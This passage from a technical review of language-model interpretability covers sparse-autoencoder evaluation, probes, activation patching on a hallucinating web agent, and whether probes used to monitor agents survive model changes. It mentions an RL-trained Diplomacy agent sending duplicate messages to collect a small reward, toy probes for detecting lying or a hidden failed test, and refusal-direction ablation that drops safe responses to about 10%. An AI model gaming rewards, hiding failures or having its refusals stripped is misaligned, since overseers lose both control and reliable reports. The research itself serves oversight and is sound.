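where p(t) is the share of the feature's total strength that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, which fits the idea that those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random copies it did not, and it was generally lower.

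SAEs on trained models find features that are missing from the random copies, but the average explanation score doesn't show this. The fault lies mainly in the evaluation, and it should recur wherever people rely on this score for language models. It may be worse for large models, since the gap between trained and random versions was wider for small ones. The type of text also matters. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess games in which SAEs found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones, and they suggest that useful concepts in chess may not be rare in the way that words are.

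### Comparisons with simple probes

An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. But if one feature already corresponds to the right concept, a probe trained on SAE features might need fewer labelled examples than one trained on the activations, which has to find a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE probes improve classification on 113 tasks, mostly with the model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a linear probe on up to 128 SAE features, choosing those whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these SAE probes with ordinary linear probes and four other standard methods. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they used validation data to select the best method for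 each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the two selected methods on separate test data.

When training data was plentiful and balanced, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain when Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than ordinary linear probes.

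In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single data set. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can create such an advantage. When they let the SAE probes use every token in a passage but limited the baselines to the last one, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token. Kantamneni and colleagues raise a similar objection to a later positive result on safety-related data by Gallifant and colleagues, who also used single-token baselines.

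In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes performed slightly better with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the team concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness, because newer designs had improved reconstruction without clearly improving probe performance.

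SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations rather than to separate particular classes, so there was little reason to expect their features to beat a probe trained for the task. The same should hold for other models. The earlier positive results seem to come from how the SAEs were evaluated, and similar results are likely wherever researchers compare SAEs with weak baselines.

SAEs may still be useful when nobody knows what to look for. In one data set of human and AI-written text, the features that best separated the two responded to punctuation, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later got the same clue from an ordinary probe by checking which tokens it scored highest in a large text collection, so the SAE's main advantage here was that its features already had names.

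### Unfamiliar languages and combinations

SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary ones when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that had been automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUROC was 0.99 in English and 0.64 after they translated the prompts into French. The feature was less active on translations into all 15 languages they tried, and inactive on the French translation.

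Discarding irrelevant features from the probe raised its AUROC on the French prompts by only 0.024, so the main problem was the "living room" feature itself. The most likely cause is that the SAE was trained on too little French text about living rooms to learn a feature that covers both languages, though the experiment doesn't rule out that the model represents the phrase differently in French. In either case, the feature's name was too broad for what it detected, and similar failures should appear wherever a new setting contains text that was rare in the SAE's training data.

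Even with a correct dictionary, an SAE may assign the wrong strengths. One could fix the dictionary and search for the best strengths for each activation vector, but this is slow, so an SAE instead trains an encoder to produce them in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the difference in loss between the encoder's strengths and the best ones an amortisation gap.

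*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that a larger encoder isn't enough to close the gap, though it should narrow it. In a toy setting, an SAE with an extra encoder layer recovered the true variables almost perfectly for combinations that had occurred in training. For a new combination of the same variables, it was completely wrong, because it assigned every input to variables that had appeared together before. Methods that compute the variables' strengths separately for each input became nearly perfect once the problem passed the threshold where theory predicts recovery is possible, but the SAEs levelled off well below that accuracy.

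This failure occurs because the encoder was trained on text that lacked certain combinations of features. Agents may be particularly prone to it, since their inputs mix tool output, code and negotiation in ways that ordinary text rarely does. This is an inference from a toy model, but one could test it in a real model by keeping the dictionary fixed and solving for the feature strengths separately on each input.

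### Concepts that last longer than a token

The SAE loss is a sum over individual tokens. Shuffling all the activation vectors before training would not change this loss, so it does not reward a feature for tracking a topic or an intention through a passage.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs assume that concepts occur independently at each point in a text and that their statistics stay constant. But they found that language models' representations use more dimensions as a text goes on, and that which concepts occur together depends on the context. Their proposed method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from the earlier text and a remainder that carries new information.

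A model's intention to hide a failed test might last through fifty messages. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could represent that intention at each token, but its training objective does not encourage it to use the same feature throughout. More training text would not fix this, because the problem comes from the objective. The problem should matter more in long agent runs than in short prompts, but how much more is unknown and would have to be tested on such runs.

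### Reading the training of a Diplomacy agent

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and negotiate in private messages. They used a public SAE to find out how the model's behaviour changed. The SAE was trained on a different model, Gemma 3 27B, so they ran the agent's messages and reasoning through Gemma and recorded which of 262,000 features were active. The features therefore describe the agent's text, not its internals.

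They looked for features that became more or less active as training progressed, and had a language model group related ones. The agent increasingly adopted a Napoleonic persona with royal titles, and switched into foreign languages. It also sent duplicate messages, presumably because it earned 0.02 points for each. More surprisingly, it began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Searches for matching text confirmed both kinds of duplication.

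In a second training run that failed to improve, the features differed from those of the successful run starting at batch 6, three batches before the rewards diverged. Most of this early warning came from a single feature, which tracked whether the agent correctly used the command that ends a phase of the game. Counting those commands would presumably have given the same warning, so the SAE was useful for identifying what to count.

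Yan and colleagues then turned the findings into hypotheses, such as "the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona", and compared these with hypotheses that another language model had drawn from summaries of the games.

| Source of hypotheses | Average helpfulness rating from three experts | Significantly helped AI judges | Helped volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | not tested |
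| Groups of SAE features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Summaries of the games | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The AI judges read two short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and decided which came later, with and without a hypothesis. The figure of 26 out of 29 probably overstates the evidence because, for a behaviour that was expected to increase, the late extract came from passages where the feature was active, while the early one was random. A judge who knew the hypothesis could then choose correctly even if the behaviour had been equally common throughout training. Drawing both extracts at random gave a similar average gain for single features and summaries, but Yan and colleagues do not report this check for the groups.

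They also put ten of the grouped hypotheses into the prompt of an untrained agent, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a t-statistic of 2.91 from ten games with the hypotheses and ten without. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the t-statistic should be only about 2.1, which is borderline evidence that the prompt helped. Since the agent received all ten hypotheses together, the test can't show which ones mattered.

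Results were mixed in a study with 32 human volunteers. Those who saw the hypothesis that the agent increasingly divides the map into spheres of influence always identified the later extract, while those who saw no hypothesis were right 48% of the time. But volunteers who saw the hypothesis about foreign languages were right only 20% of the time, although it had raised the AI judges' accuracy by 34 percentage points. On average, the 12 SAE hypotheses raised volunteers' accuracy by about 9 points, while the six hypotheses from summaries lowered it by about 17.

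Each hypothesis received only about eight answers, so any single figure could easily be wrong by 20 or 30 points. The published gains all use the same 48% baseline, so they don't account for differences in how hard the extracts were. Still, the study gives reason not to rely on expert ratings, since the volunteers did worst with the summaries, which the experts rated most helpful.

Part of the cause is that the evaluation used short extracts. A shift in strategy over a whole game may not be visible in 250 tokens, and Yan and colleagues expect both kinds of hypothesis to be more useful with longer extracts. Several of the pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language. The same problem should arise wherever people use a rarely active feature to judge short samples, whichever model wrote them.

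## Patching and circuit discovery in agents that act over many steps

The SAE in the Diplomacy study helped show how an agent's messages changed during training, but it belonged to a different model, so it couldn't show what in the agent's network produced them. Activation patching could in principle do this, because it intervenes on the network itself. But researchers mostly developed it on short prompts with one-word answers, while an agent takes many actions in a row, each of which changes the input to the next.

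### Patching a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of patching that many later studies follow. Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the model answers "Paris". The clean run uses this prompt as it is. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors of the tokens that name the Eiffel Tower, and the probability of "Paris" falls. In the restored run, they keep the noise but patch in one activation vector from the clean run. Then

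recovery = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

If the probability is 0.30 in the clean run, 0.05 in the noised run and 0.20 after patching, the recovery is 0.15. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports recovery as a share of the probability lost to noise, which in this example is 0.15/0.25, or 60%.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, an early language model, using ten samples of noise for each piece of text. The model's average probability for the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run. Restoring the most effective vector at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower", brought the average probability to 19.5%. They took this as a sign that the model processes facts about the subject at that token.

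They also point out that restoring the last layer's clean activation at the last prompt token fully recovers the clean prediction for any prompt and any fact, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. A large recovery at that position therefore shows only how much the noise had damaged the prediction.

### How patching can mislead on a single prompt

Networks can compensate for damage. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises two earlier examples. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found "backup heads", which take over a job only when researchers disrupt the heads that normally do it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar self-repair, which they called the hydra effect. Suppose that component A adds 3 to the right answer's score and component B adds nothing, but B adds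 2.5 once A is gone. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.5, so A looks unimportant even though it contributed the full 3 points in the normal run.

Patching can also produce an effect through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that when researchers patch a single direction within an activation vector to test whether it represents a feature, the output can change as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

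Suppose, as a toy example, that an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for prompts about Paris and −1 for prompts about Rome, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but a positive value would make later layers write "Paris". The model normally gets its answer from somewhere else. Now suppose we patch the Paris prompt's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the Rome prompt's activation, (−1, 0). The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that part to the Rome activation gives (0, 1), so the model writes "Paris".

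The diagonal only seems to represent the city, because the patch worked by switching on a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use. Patching the whole vector would give (1, 0) and change nothing, which exposes the illusion in this example. Makelov and colleagues argue that researchers need additional evidence before concluding that the model uses a direction, though they don't reject patching directions.

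The circuit a method finds can also depend heavily on the performance measure and on the threshold for keeping a component (Conmy et al., 2023; Miller et al., 2024; both cited in Sun, 2025, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*). For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers, and removing a component reduces the right answer's lead in log-odds by 2 on each of two prompts. If the lead was 4 on the first prompt, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.98 to 0.88. If it was 1 on the second, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The component matters equally on both prompts when measured by the lead, but over four times as much on the second when measured by probability.

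Finally, several circuits may fit the same evidence. Hochman and colleagues looked for the layers a model needs to process a name like "Angela Merkel" in order to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They used 2,000 such prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first found the earliest layer after which the name needed no further processing. Then they skipped as many of the earlier layers as they could, substituting activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

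The remaining layers form a path that is enough to retrieve the fact. When Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring the path to end early, they found a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. In LLaMA, the second path was longer on average (9.5 steps versus 5.9) and ended around layer 14 instead of layer 5. For about a third of the prompts in each model, they could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

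Two teams with different search rules could therefore publish different circuits for the same fact, both backed by successful patching experiments. The second path's endpoint also depends on the corruption. When Hochman and colleagues filled the gaps with an earlier state of the same name instead of another person's activations, the second path in LLaMA ended near layer 18, though its length hardly changed. They caution that the model may not use the second path in ordinary runs. Their search also stops at the first path it finds under each rule, so other paths may exist.

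### An agent that clicks on things that aren't there

Aghzal and colleagues tried these methods on an agent that browses live websites. It runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, and has up to ten steps per task. At each step, the prompt contains the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps, and a list of available actions. The agent writes one short sentence of reasoning and then an action. Each action includes a selector, which is text that identifies an element of the page.

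Aghzal and colleagues count an action as hallucinated if it isn't in the list. The agent took 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, and 32.6% of them were hallucinated. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist, although it could have clicked on a link called "Shop". A selector with one miscopied character also counts, but the most common errors were actions on plausible elements that did not exist, such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find".

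They tried to correct these errors by strengthening or weakening particular attention heads and feed-forward layers and, separately, by steering the model with a direction taken from a linear probe for hallucinated actions. To get this direction, they divided each of the probe's weights by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation entry, scaled the result to length 1, and pointed it towards valid actions. The last column of this table applies their results to 1,000 actions, of which 326 would be errors without intervention.

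| Intervention | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken | Errors left per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in layer 22 tripled, feed-forward layers 22–24 halved | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| The same, with heads in layer 27 also tripled | 5.9% | 27.6% | 493 |
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% | 264 |
| Steering at the start of the selector | 85.4% | 7.0% | 95 |
| The same steering after a change of list format | 58.1% | 7.0% | 184 |

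The first row shows the best result from a long series of component interventions. Steering at the start of the selector did far better at the strength used in the table, but at twice that strength it fixed no errors and broke 97% of valid actions.

The steering results also rest on few cases. The published percentages are consistent with steering having fixed 35 of about 41 errors in the original test set and 18 of about 31 in the new format. The 85% rate on the original set is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so it would probably be somewhat lower on new data.

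### Many components and many inputs

Circuit discovery assumes that a few components are responsible for most of a behavior. To test this, Aghzal and colleagues took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action and, one component at a time, multiplied the output of each feed-forward layer by ten and added noise to each attention head. Most of these changes had little effect on the probability of a valid selector. The errors they did cause looked unlike the agent's natural errors. For instance, amplifying layer 15 turned a valid selector into a string of characters ending in a long row of zeros, whereas a typical natural error was "Search make, model, or keyword".

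Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. That seems plausible, but the single-component tests are weak evidence for it. A tenfold amplification pushes the network far outside its normal range, so the nonsense it produced doesn't show what layer 15 does in an ordinary run. Noise in a single head should have little effect if other heads compensate. The joint interventions are better evidence because the best of them fixed only 8.9% of errors, but the researchers tried only some of the possible combinations.

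Steering along a single direction at a single layer was nevertheless enough to fix most errors, so the relevant information may be concentrated in the activations even if many components contribute to it. But steering can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in the example with Paris and Rome. The agent's errors may therefore not normally arise along that direction, even though the 85% result shows that it can control the agent's choice.

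Patching also assumes that researchers can identify the part of the input that matters. Aghzal and colleagues took the cases where the agent wrote "Search" and added noise to different parts of the prompt and response. The probability of "Search" was 0.672 with noise in the task description and 0.325 with noise in the action list. This suggests the list matters more, but the list is usually much longer than the task description, so the noise also affected many more tokens.

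They then restored clean activations and recovered up to 0.360 of the probability lost to noise in the action list. This figure is little evidence of where the computation happens, because it comes from the last layer and apparently from the token at which the model predicts the selector, where restoration always recovers everything, as Meng and colleagues noted. The numbers fit this explanation. Restoration brought the probability to 0.685 (0.325 + 0.360) with noise in the list, and to 0.684 with noise in the task description, where the largest recovery was 0.012, also at the last layer. Both totals are presumably the probability in the clean run. Restoring the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer recovered at most 0.075.

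Even a correct finding that the action list matters would not explain why the agent invented a search box. If replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", researchers know which fact the model used. But an action list has dozens of properties that might lead to the error, and noise disrupts all of them at once.

The input that matters also differs from step to step. When Aghzal and colleagues added noise to the list on steps with valid actions, the agent changed its choice only if the selector appeared nowhere else. In about half of the steps, the agent had already used the same selector and could copy it from the record of its earlier actions. This resembles the backup heads, except that the backup is in the prompt. Averaging over all steps would hide this difference. For example, if noise changed the choice in 80% of steps without such a record and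 in none of the others, the average would be about 40%.

### Runs that stop being comparable

Patching between a valid and a hallucinated action requires two runs that differ in one controlled respect. The agent's valid and hallucinated actions come from different pages and tasks, so Aghzal and colleagues tried to construct matched pairs. They took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list of available actions, and ran the agent again. The agent hallucinated in only 38% of cases. It chose another valid action in the other 62%, according to *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier version of the study by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues.

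At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time. The similarity between their pages, measured as the share of all their words that appear in both, had fallen from 1 to 0.52. If researchers copied activations from one run to the other at this point, they would also transfer the effects of the different page. Live websites change on their own, so the deletion may not have caused all of these differences. Rerunning unaltered episodes would show how much the runs differ without it.

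These results don't rule out patching within the first altered step. At that step the page is unchanged and the prompts differ by one list entry, so the 38% of cases that produced an error could serve as pairs if researchers can align the tokens around the missing entry. These cases would be an unusual sample, though, because an agent that invents an element after losing its first choice may have had no good alternative on the page, while many of its natural errors may occur on pages with several good options.

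### When the agent makes its choice

Researchers who patch a single step also assume that the decision happens there. The earlier version of the study distinguishes surface-level failures, such as a malformed command, from trajectory-level failures, which develop over several steps. For example, an agent may misjudge the website at step 3, take several actions that work as intended, and get stuck at step 8. Patching at step 8 could then identify the components that write the useless action without revealing the earlier misjudgment that caused it.

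Aghzal and colleagues looked for early signs of an error within a step. They trained linear probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 actions from other episodes. At the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, the best probe predicted hallucinated actions with an AUROC of 0.80. They interpret this as evidence that the error is already determined at that point.

A probe could also reach 0.80 by recognising pages on which errors are common, such as long pages without a search box, even if the agent is still undecided. Kale and Vishwanath tested a similar possibility for prompt injections by training a classifier on text length and position alone, and a similar comparison would help here. Steering at the end of the prompt is somewhat better evidence of an early decision. It fixed 41.5% of errors, so activations there do influence the action. But steering at the start of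 the selector fixed about twice as many, so much of the choice may still be open when the agent begins to write.

At the start of the selector, the probes' signal was already strong in the first layer, where the network has done very little processing. The probes may be picking up what the agent has just written. If the agent has written in its reasoning that it will search for the car, an invented search box is a likely next step. The probes would then be useful as an alarm, but not as evidence of a hidden decision.

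### A direction tied to the list's format

The probes and the steering direction partly depended on how the prompt presented the actions. Aghzal and colleagues replaced the original JSON list with a numbered list and asked the agent to answer in the new format. The probes became considerably less accurate, and steering fixed 58% of errors instead of 85%, even though the tasks and selectors were the same.

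They conclude that the direction mixes hallucination with format. But steering still fixed more than half of the errors and broke no more valid actions than before, so part of what the direction captures seems common to both formats. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were so few test cases. Training on several formats would be an obvious remedy to try, as it was for Kumar's probes when the style changed.

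A public SAE for the same model was less helpful. Of its 131,072 features, the ten that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the errors. Aghzal and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's training on ordinary text. The choice of layer may also be a cause. They applied the SAE to the last layer because patching had shown the largest recovery there, though that recovery was probably automatic. Features at an earlier layer, such as layer 17, where steering worked best, might have been more informative.

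### What long answers already show

Some of these difficulties arise without an agent. Hochman and colleagues found that retrieving a single fact involves several layers and more than one sufficient path, so a search for one small circuit can fail on a short prompt too.

The components that matter can also vary with the input in very simple tasks. Sun studied how Gemma 2 2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun used a fast approximation to patching to rank more than 79,000 connections in the network by estimated importance. The combinations fell into about five groups, and the rankings differed depending on which number was longer. Sometimes the model's accuracy changed by more than 20% when the longer number moved from one side to the other. A circuit found on one kind of addition problem may therefore not accurately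 describe how the model solves another.

Suitable comparisons are also rare outside agents. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, analysed the errors of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. For each error, they looked for the first wrong token and for an alternative that would have put the model back on the right track. They then calculated how much each input token contributed to

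Δ = score(wrong token) − score(alternative)

Measuring Δ needs only one run because it compares two possible continuations of the same text. Δ had to exceed 1, meaning the model assigned the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

| Benchmark | Errors | Average input length in tokens | Errors with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
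| Agent tasks | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| Writing code | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

The agent tasks had the lowest share of usable pairs, but the share for instruction-following tasks was only slightly higher, even though their inputs were over 200 times shorter. Tan, Zhang and colleagues used a larger model for the agent tasks than for mathematics and code, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that length is not the main obstacle. Many errors may have no single token whose replacement would fix them.

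Where a pair existed, the method often gave a plausible explanation. In one case, a model that had been told not to use commas wrote one anyway, and the word "commas" in the instruction had not made the comma less likely. Giving too little weight to a relevant part of the input, as in this case, was the most common pattern. The researchers identified these patterns by hand, but they also found that masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to change the model's prediction. Many errors in mathematics remained unexplained. The researchers leave errors that build up over several steps to future work, so the method doesn't yet cover the agent failures that are hardest to patch.

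### Patching more than one token

Almost all patching studies measure a single output token. Sun proposes two measures for longer outputs. Let P be the model's distribution over next tokens and P′ its distribution after the patch. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. Sun's next-token measure adds it up over the answer, always supplying the correct earlier tokens:

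Σ KL(P(tᵢ | correct tokens before i) ‖ P′(tᵢ | correct tokens before i))

The joint-token measure compares the probabilities of whole answers. It is the same sum, except that the earlier tokens are those the unpatched model would write, averaged over all the sequences it could write. Computing this average takes a lot of compute for long answers.

Both measures score the patched model on text that the patched model did not write. That is reasonable for a sum with a few digits. But if a patch makes a web agent click on "Shop" instead of "Search", most of what follows depends on the page that opens next, which neither measure includes.

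Other studies let generation continue after the patch. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) starts with two answers to the same prompt, one correct and one hallucinated. It copies an activation vector from one run into the other at a chosen point and checks whether the rest of the answer changes from wrong to right or the reverse. Controls test whether an activation from a different prompt, or any arbitrary change, has the same effect. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies activations from a run with written reasoning into one that answers the same question directly, so the two runs can differ in length.

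The design with two answers to one prompt could help with web agents. Researchers could sample several actions from the same prompt and patch between a valid one and a hallucinated one, without deleting anything from the list. This would only cover steps at which the agent sometimes produces a valid action and sometimes a hallucinated one. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* has a similar restriction and used only eight prompts.

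### What the environment adds

A language model writing a long answer also takes its own words as input, so an early change can alter everything that follows. But researchers who have saved the text can restart the model from any point. With an agent, they must also restore the environment. This is possible in a simulation such as AgentDojo but usually not on a live website, so some of the difficulty in the web study comes from its choice of environment.

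A patch that changes a web agent's action also changes the next page the agent sees, so restoring the environment would not make later steps comparable. Researchers could instead continue the run many times with and without the patch and compare how often the agent completes the task. This would measure the patch's total effect, including its effects through the website, but would not identify which later computations were responsible.

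The earlier version of the web study adds that the same computation can have different results in different environments. An agent may choose "Shop" through the same computation on two visits but succeed only on the first, because a pop-up covers the link on the second. Researchers who looked only at the network would find no difference between the success and the failure, so they would also need to record the state of the website.

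Aghzal and colleagues argue that robots, tool-using agents and coding agents present the same difficulties. They base this on published accounts of how such agents fail, not on experiments with the agents' activations. Their own evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, one type of error and an agent that writes one sentence of reasoning per step. An agent that reasons at length might make its choice in the written text, where it would be easier to find.

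The benefit of steering also depends on how often the agent errs. At the reported rates, steering removes 85.4% of errors and spoils 7.0% of valid actions. If e is the share of actions that are errors, the two effects cancel when 0.854e = 0.070(1 − e), which gives e ≈ 7.6%. An agent that errs less often than that would do worse with constant steering, even if the direction worked as well as it did in the study.

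## When the model itself changes

A company that monitors its agents with a probe will eventually change the underlying model, whether by switching to a newer one, training the old one further, or compressing it to save money. Its engineers then need to know whether the old probe still works on the changed model's activations, whether a new probe trained the same way would work, and whether the new probe would make the same mistakes as the old one.

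These questions can have different answers. In the earlier example, a probe learned to detect an instruction to lie. The instruction raised the first entry of the activation vector to 4, lying raised the second to 1, and training gave w = (4, 1) with a threshold of 8.5. Suppose a new model computes the same things but stores them in the opposite order. An instructed liar is now at (1, 4) and scores 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8, so the old probe misses every lie. Retraining on the same kind of data gives w = (1, 4), which scores each liar 17 and catches them all. But a model that refused the instruction is at (0, 4) and scores 16, so the new probe wrongly flags it. The old probe therefore stopped working on the new model, and retraining restored its ability to catch lies but also reproduced its original error.

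### What the transfer tests measure

Much of the evidence concerns SAEs, because training them takes a lot of compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that its public collection took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. If every fine-tuned or compressed model needed its own collection, few people would have enough compute to study it.

Researchers usually judge a reused SAE by two numbers. One is the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstructions miss,

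unexplained variance = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. The other is the loss added, which is how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x. Both concern only the quality of the reconstruction, so an SAE would get exactly the same scores if someone shuffled the names of all its features.

### From base models to chat models

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers fine-tune it on instructions and conversations to produce a chat model, which answers questions and refuses some requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on both versions of several models and swapped them. These are their results for Mistral-7B on ordinary text:

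| SAE trained on | Applied to | Loss added | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 0.12 | 68.1% | 95 |
| Chat model | Base model | 0.28 | 52.6% | 72 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 0.08 | 69.2% | 101 |
| Base model | Chat model | 0.10 | 60.9% | 126 |

The base SAE did nearly as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, judged by the loss added, although it explained less variance and used more features. In the other direction, the loss added more than doubled. The percentages that Kissane and colleagues emphasise make this hard to see. They report the share of loss recovered,

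(loss with x set to zero − loss with the SAE) / (loss with x set to zero − ordinary loss)

For the chat SAE on the base model, this is (10.37 − 1.79) / (10.37 − 1.51), or about 97%, compared with 99% for the base model's own SAE. The figures are close mainly because zeroing the activations ruins the model's predictions, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is unrealistic.

Results were similar for a small Qwen model, but the SAEs did not transfer for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed by an unusually large amount during fine-tuning. In all three models, the swapped SAEs also failed on activations of extreme size, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. These made up less than 1% of the total, and the table leaves them out. For Mistral, Kissane and colleagues fixed this by training the base SAE on the chat model for another 5 million tokens.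 Its reconstructions were then similar in quality to those of a new SAE trained on 800 million tokens. They did not test whether the resulting features were as interpretable.

Lieberum and colleagues found much the same in the larger Gemma 2 9B. They had the chat model write 1,024 responses and reconstructed its activations with both kinds of SAE. The base SAEs added almost as little loss as the chat SAEs but left more variance unexplained. They suggest that fine-tuning may mostly reweight old features and add some new ones that rarely affect the next token. Those new features might be the ones an auditor cares about. A feature that changes one response in ten thousand would barely move the average loss, even if that response were deceptive. The chat SAEs were also a fairly weak standard of comparison, because they were trained on ordinary documents in chat formatting rather than on conversations.

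An SAE can also perform similarly on two models but poorly on both. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used the same base SAE on two versions of Gemma 2 2B and measured a loss added of 0.863 in the base version and 0.886 in the chat version. The paper correctly concludes that the SAE transfers, but the SAE lost a lot of information in both models. A loss added of 0.86 means that the probability the model typically gives to the right next token falls by a factor of about 2.4 (e^0.86).

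Chat models are also given different text from base models, so a test that changes both can make a problem with the inputs look like a problem with the model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Moving from web text to chat text, with the base model unchanged, increased unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model then added another 2 to 3%. The Qwen models showed almost no change at either step, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

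*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk et al., 2024) reports mixed results for narrower fine-tuning. SAEs trained on the base models transferred reasonably well to a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, but much worse to a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned to write Python. The average cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. This suggests that comparing activations, which requires no labels, could be a useful check before reusing a tool, though two models are too few to establish how reliable the check is.

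The Python model came from the chat version of Gemma 2B, and Kissane and colleagues had found that the step from base to chat was enough to break transfer in that model. The results therefore don't show that training on code breaks SAEs and training on mathematics doesn't. Transfer to the Python model also didn't fail completely, because some individual features still behaved similarly.

### The same features on different text

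If a base SAE reconstructs a chat model's activations well, one might assume that its features keep their meaning. Galichin and colleagues tested this by running the base and chat models on identical web text and picking out the tokens where their activations differed most, about 13 to 17% of the total. They compared the sets of active features using

overlap = number active in both models / number active in at least one

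The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Their SAEs allow 100 active features per token, so the two models shared between about 18 and 67. The SAE still captured much of what had changed in the chat model. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the SAE remains useful but fine-tuning changes when its features are active. Adding random noise to the base model's activations, equal in size to the change from fine-tuning, would show how much of the turnover any disturbance of that size would cause.

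They then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For the base and chat models separately, they found the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They combined each list's dictionary entries to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of request. The approximation built from the chat model's list had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with that direction, but removing it from the activations worked about as well as removing the direction itself. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing the approximation built from the base model's list lowered the share only to about 70%.

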